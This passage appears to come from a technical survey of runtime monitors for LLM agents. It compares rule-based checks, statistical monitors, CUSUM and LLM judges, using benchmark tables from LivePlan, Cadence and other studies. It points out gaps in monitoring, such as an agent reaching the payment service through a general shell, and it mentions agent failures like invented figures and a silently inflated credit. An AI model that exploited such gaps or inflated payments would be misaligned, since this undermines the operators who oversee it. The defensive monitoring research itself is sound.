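A rule that remembers earlier steps has to distinguish attempted actions from those that took effect. If the shop's monitor blocks the refund retry at step 7 and then treats the run as permanently in violation, it will also block a correct refund after the agent has checked the order. The paper recommends judging each new call by what has actually happened so far, and keeping the blocked attempt in the log for later review.

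The monitor's input also needs to identify which case each approval belongs to. In the test, without incident identifiers in its input, the temporal monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission for a report about another. When it received the reporting calls but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. Not counting diagnostic steps can also cause errors, because it makes an old approval look more recent than it is.

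The paper proves that blocking can keep every completed sequence of actions safe, but only if every action passes through the monitor one at a time, the monitor rejects every unsafe action, and a missing or late verdict counts as a rejection. The guarantee would not hold if the shop's agent could also reach the payment service through a general command line.

Monitors add little delay. In a benchmark with monitors that did no real work, a guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor and 1.17 milliseconds with eight.

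### Fixed checks against a statistical monitor

Dubey compared fixed checks directly with his one-class monitor on a task where the agent had to collect figures with tools and state a total. Both checks work without the correct answer: one recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task requires.

| Runs | Failures caught by total check | Failures caught by both checks | False alarms of checks | Failures caught by monitor | False alarms of monitor |
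|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 |
| 120 new runs | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 | – | – |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the runs at temperature 0.2, so those runs are not a fair test. He therefore froze the checks and collected 120 new runs on different tasks. The last row shows these runs. The detection rates fell slightly, by no more than chance could explain. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of the 8 failures labelled as hallucinated.

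The checks raised no alarms in 63 healthy runs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation used for calibration runs in the section on false alarms. The 64 new healthy runs give nearly the same limit. The monitor raised 11 false alarms, which puts its true rate between about 10% and 29%. The checks therefore do have a lower false-alarm rate, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

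The comparison also favours the checks because they contain knowledge about the task. A correct total will normally match the agent's tool results, so the total check should raise few false alarms. The required-calls check raised detection from 60% to 96%, but it needs a list of necessary calls for each task, and it could raise more false alarms when a task can be completed in several valid ways. For example, if the shop's agent could find the kettle's price in the ticket, a rule requiring get_order would flag a correct run that skipped that call.

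The checks did not need recalibration for a new model. On the same 120 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten healthy runs. The statistical monitor, by contrast, had performed no better than chance when Dubey moved it from Qwen to Llama. With only ten healthy runs, the checks' true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

Dubey also tested several narrower checks. One compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts an upper limit of about 0.16% on its false-alarm rate. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content and 44% of the loops, but no other type of injected failure. In 215 of the 218 runs where it fired, it did so within one step of the failure's onset.

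Another check, five lines long, flags a run if the agent's last step is empty or contains only a tool call. It caught all seven runs in which the agent had stopped early, a failure that the statistical monitor missed, and raised no false alarms in that set of 30 runs. It would not catch an agent that gives up with a polite message, as many did in Naagarajan and Streif's customer service runs.

A third check flags any amount of money the agent mentions that neither appears in a tool result nor follows from tool results by arithmetic. When Dubey provoked the agent into inventing figures, this check caught 6 of 11 invented inputs, while the wider set of checks caught all 26 fabrications. The check must allow only limited arithmetic. In the support run, $380.00 appears in no tool result, but it is ten times $38.00, so a check that allowed multiplication by any number would accept it.

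### Repairing the flagged runs

A fixed check can identify what is wrong, which can help the agent correct itself. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let each continue with fresh model calls. He did this three times with each of several messages to the agent.

| Message after the rollback | Failures recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
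| None, only a new attempt | 16% | 14.7 |
| Name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| General request to check again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The finding, including its values | 36% | 8.1 |
| Instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |
| Adaptive choice | 21% | 10.6 |

The control is the new attempt without a message, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try by luck. Only naming the failed check kept a significant advantage over the control after correction for five comparisons (p = 0.0005). This does not show that it works better than the other messages, since 45% and 36% of 55 runs differ by only five runs. Giving the agent more information did not seem to help. Of the 55 messages with values, 26 contained the correct total, yet they led to no more recoveries than the general request.

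Across all 120 runs, telling the agent which check had failed raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them. A policy triggered by the statistical monitor would also have restarted some of the correct runs.

A retry does little when the tool itself is faulty. In a separate live test that ran each of five injected faults five times, the only fault that retries fixed was a sudden change of goal, which they fixed in four of its five runs. After a tool failure, the agent fetched the same broken result again. The intervention still saved time by ending every loop at step 10 instead of step 30. In the support run, a retry might have prevented the inflated credit, but the payment service would still have been down.

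### An older result from server logs

Researchers studying server logs reached a similar conclusion before most of the work on agents. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, examined the public datasets used to compare deep sequence models. They found that most of the anomalies do not depend on the order of events, and that simple detectors achieve high detection rates. Many anomalous sequences, for example, contain a type of event that never occurs in normal ones.

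Such data can be very repetitive. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes HDFS, a widely used dataset from a distributed file system, with 575,061 sessions and 29 types of event. Counting how often each type occurs in a session, regardless of order, gives only 589 distinct sets of counts, and 99.96% of sessions have the same counts as at least one other session. Few sessions would therefore be new to a detector that had memorised these counts.

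The way researchers label the data can also make order irrelevant. *Try with Simpler* (2023), which evaluates a simple statistical method on five log datasets, treats some sequences as anomalous if they contain at least one anomalous message. A detector can find such a sequence by recognising that message, without modelling the messages around it.

Agent benchmarks can have the same weakness. If most failed runs contain one step that is wrong by itself, like the $380.00 credit, a rule can score as well as a sequence model, and the benchmark won't show what the sequence model adds. Principal component analysis outscored the more complex DeepLog in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

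### What rules miss

Rules are harder to write for open-ended work such as fixing software bugs. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor that uses ten rules to recognise when a coding agent has gone off course. The monitor assigns each action to a phase, such as searching the code, reproducing the bug, editing or testing. It blocks an action that skips a necessary phase or continues a loop. If the agent repeats an earlier action or stays in one phase for seven steps, the monitor lets it continue but adds advice.

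The seven-step limit comes from earlier runs, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.61 when it did not. These averages are close, so the limit can't separate good runs from bad ones cleanly. On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan's rules matched 78% of unmonitored runs, although the agents solved about half of the tasks, so more than half of the successful runs must have matched at least one rule. A monitor that stopped every flagged run would be unusable, but unnecessary advice does less damage.

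The next table shows the share of tasks solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark. The advice comes either from fixed texts or from a stronger language model.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Rules with fixed advice | Model's advice every five steps | Rules with model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
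| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Rules worked well for deciding when to ask the stronger model, but fixed advice helped much less than the model's own advice. The difference was even clearer on tasks where two runs without a monitor had given the same outcome. On those tasks, fixed advice raised success by 0 to 4 percentage points, and the model's advice raised it by 3 to 10 points. Part of the gain from the model's advice presumably comes from having a stronger model help with the task.

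In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested LivePlan with a different agent, and 152 of 300 tasks failed. In 35 of those failures (23%), the agent edited the wrong part of the code, wrote faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem. No rule fired, because the rules check the agent's sequence of actions, which looked normal.

Rules also have to match the agent's tools. LivePlan relies on a mapping from each action to a phase, and Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that someone has to adjust it by hand for every new agent. They wrote a new set of rules for Moatless, which has 11 structured tools. The other agent in their main test, mini-swe-agent, does everything through shell commands, which are harder to sort into phases. Both agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.2 supplied the advice.

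| Monitor | mini-swe-agent | Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| Rules with fixed advice | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 35.3% |
| Model inspects every five steps | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 39.7% |

Cadence has a language model inspect the run after the first five steps. It then lengthens the interval by two steps after each mild verdict and resets it to five after a serious one. Cadence solved clearly more tasks than LivePlan on the shell-based agent, but its lead on Moatless was not statistically significant. With structured tools, LivePlan also did better than inspection every five steps. Each paper finds its own system best, so an independent comparison would be more reliable.

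A rule that checks one run at a time also misses gradual shifts. If the shop's agent begins to give store credit more often, each credit can still be within the spending cap and follow the required steps. The CUSUM from the previous section will detect this change. The two methods work well together, since an operator can log how often each rule fires and use a CUSUM to detect when that rate rises.

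### Choosing a method

Rules are a sensible starting point because an operator can write them before the agent has produced any runs. The other methods are for failures that nobody can specify exactly or that become visible only over many steps. The second column of the table gives about how many steps each method needs after the onset, and the third gives the data it needs. The figures for CUSUM come from the tool-error and store-credit examples, so they will differ for other signals.

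| Failure | Steps needed | Data needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool or excessive payment | none, if the check runs before the call | written policy | rule |
| Skipped call or wrong total | none, if the check runs before the answer goes out | complete tool results and a list of required calls | rule |
| Agent stops without an answer | none | the last step | rule |
| Malformed tool result | one | the forms each tool can return | rule |
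| Loop of identical calls | two or three | tool names and arguments | rule |
| Wrong value in the correct format | one | an outside reference, such as a price list | rule |
| More errors or slower calls within a run | nine or more | at least 59 healthy runs for a 5% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence | CUSUM over steps |
| Gradual change across runs | dozens of runs | the normal rate and the smallest change worth detecting | CUSUM over runs |
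| Familiar steps in an unusual order | one or two | 100 or more healthy runs of a fairly fixed workflow | sequence model |
| Goal drift or faulty reasoning | about five, if the judge inspects every five steps | the text of the run and the task | LLM judge |
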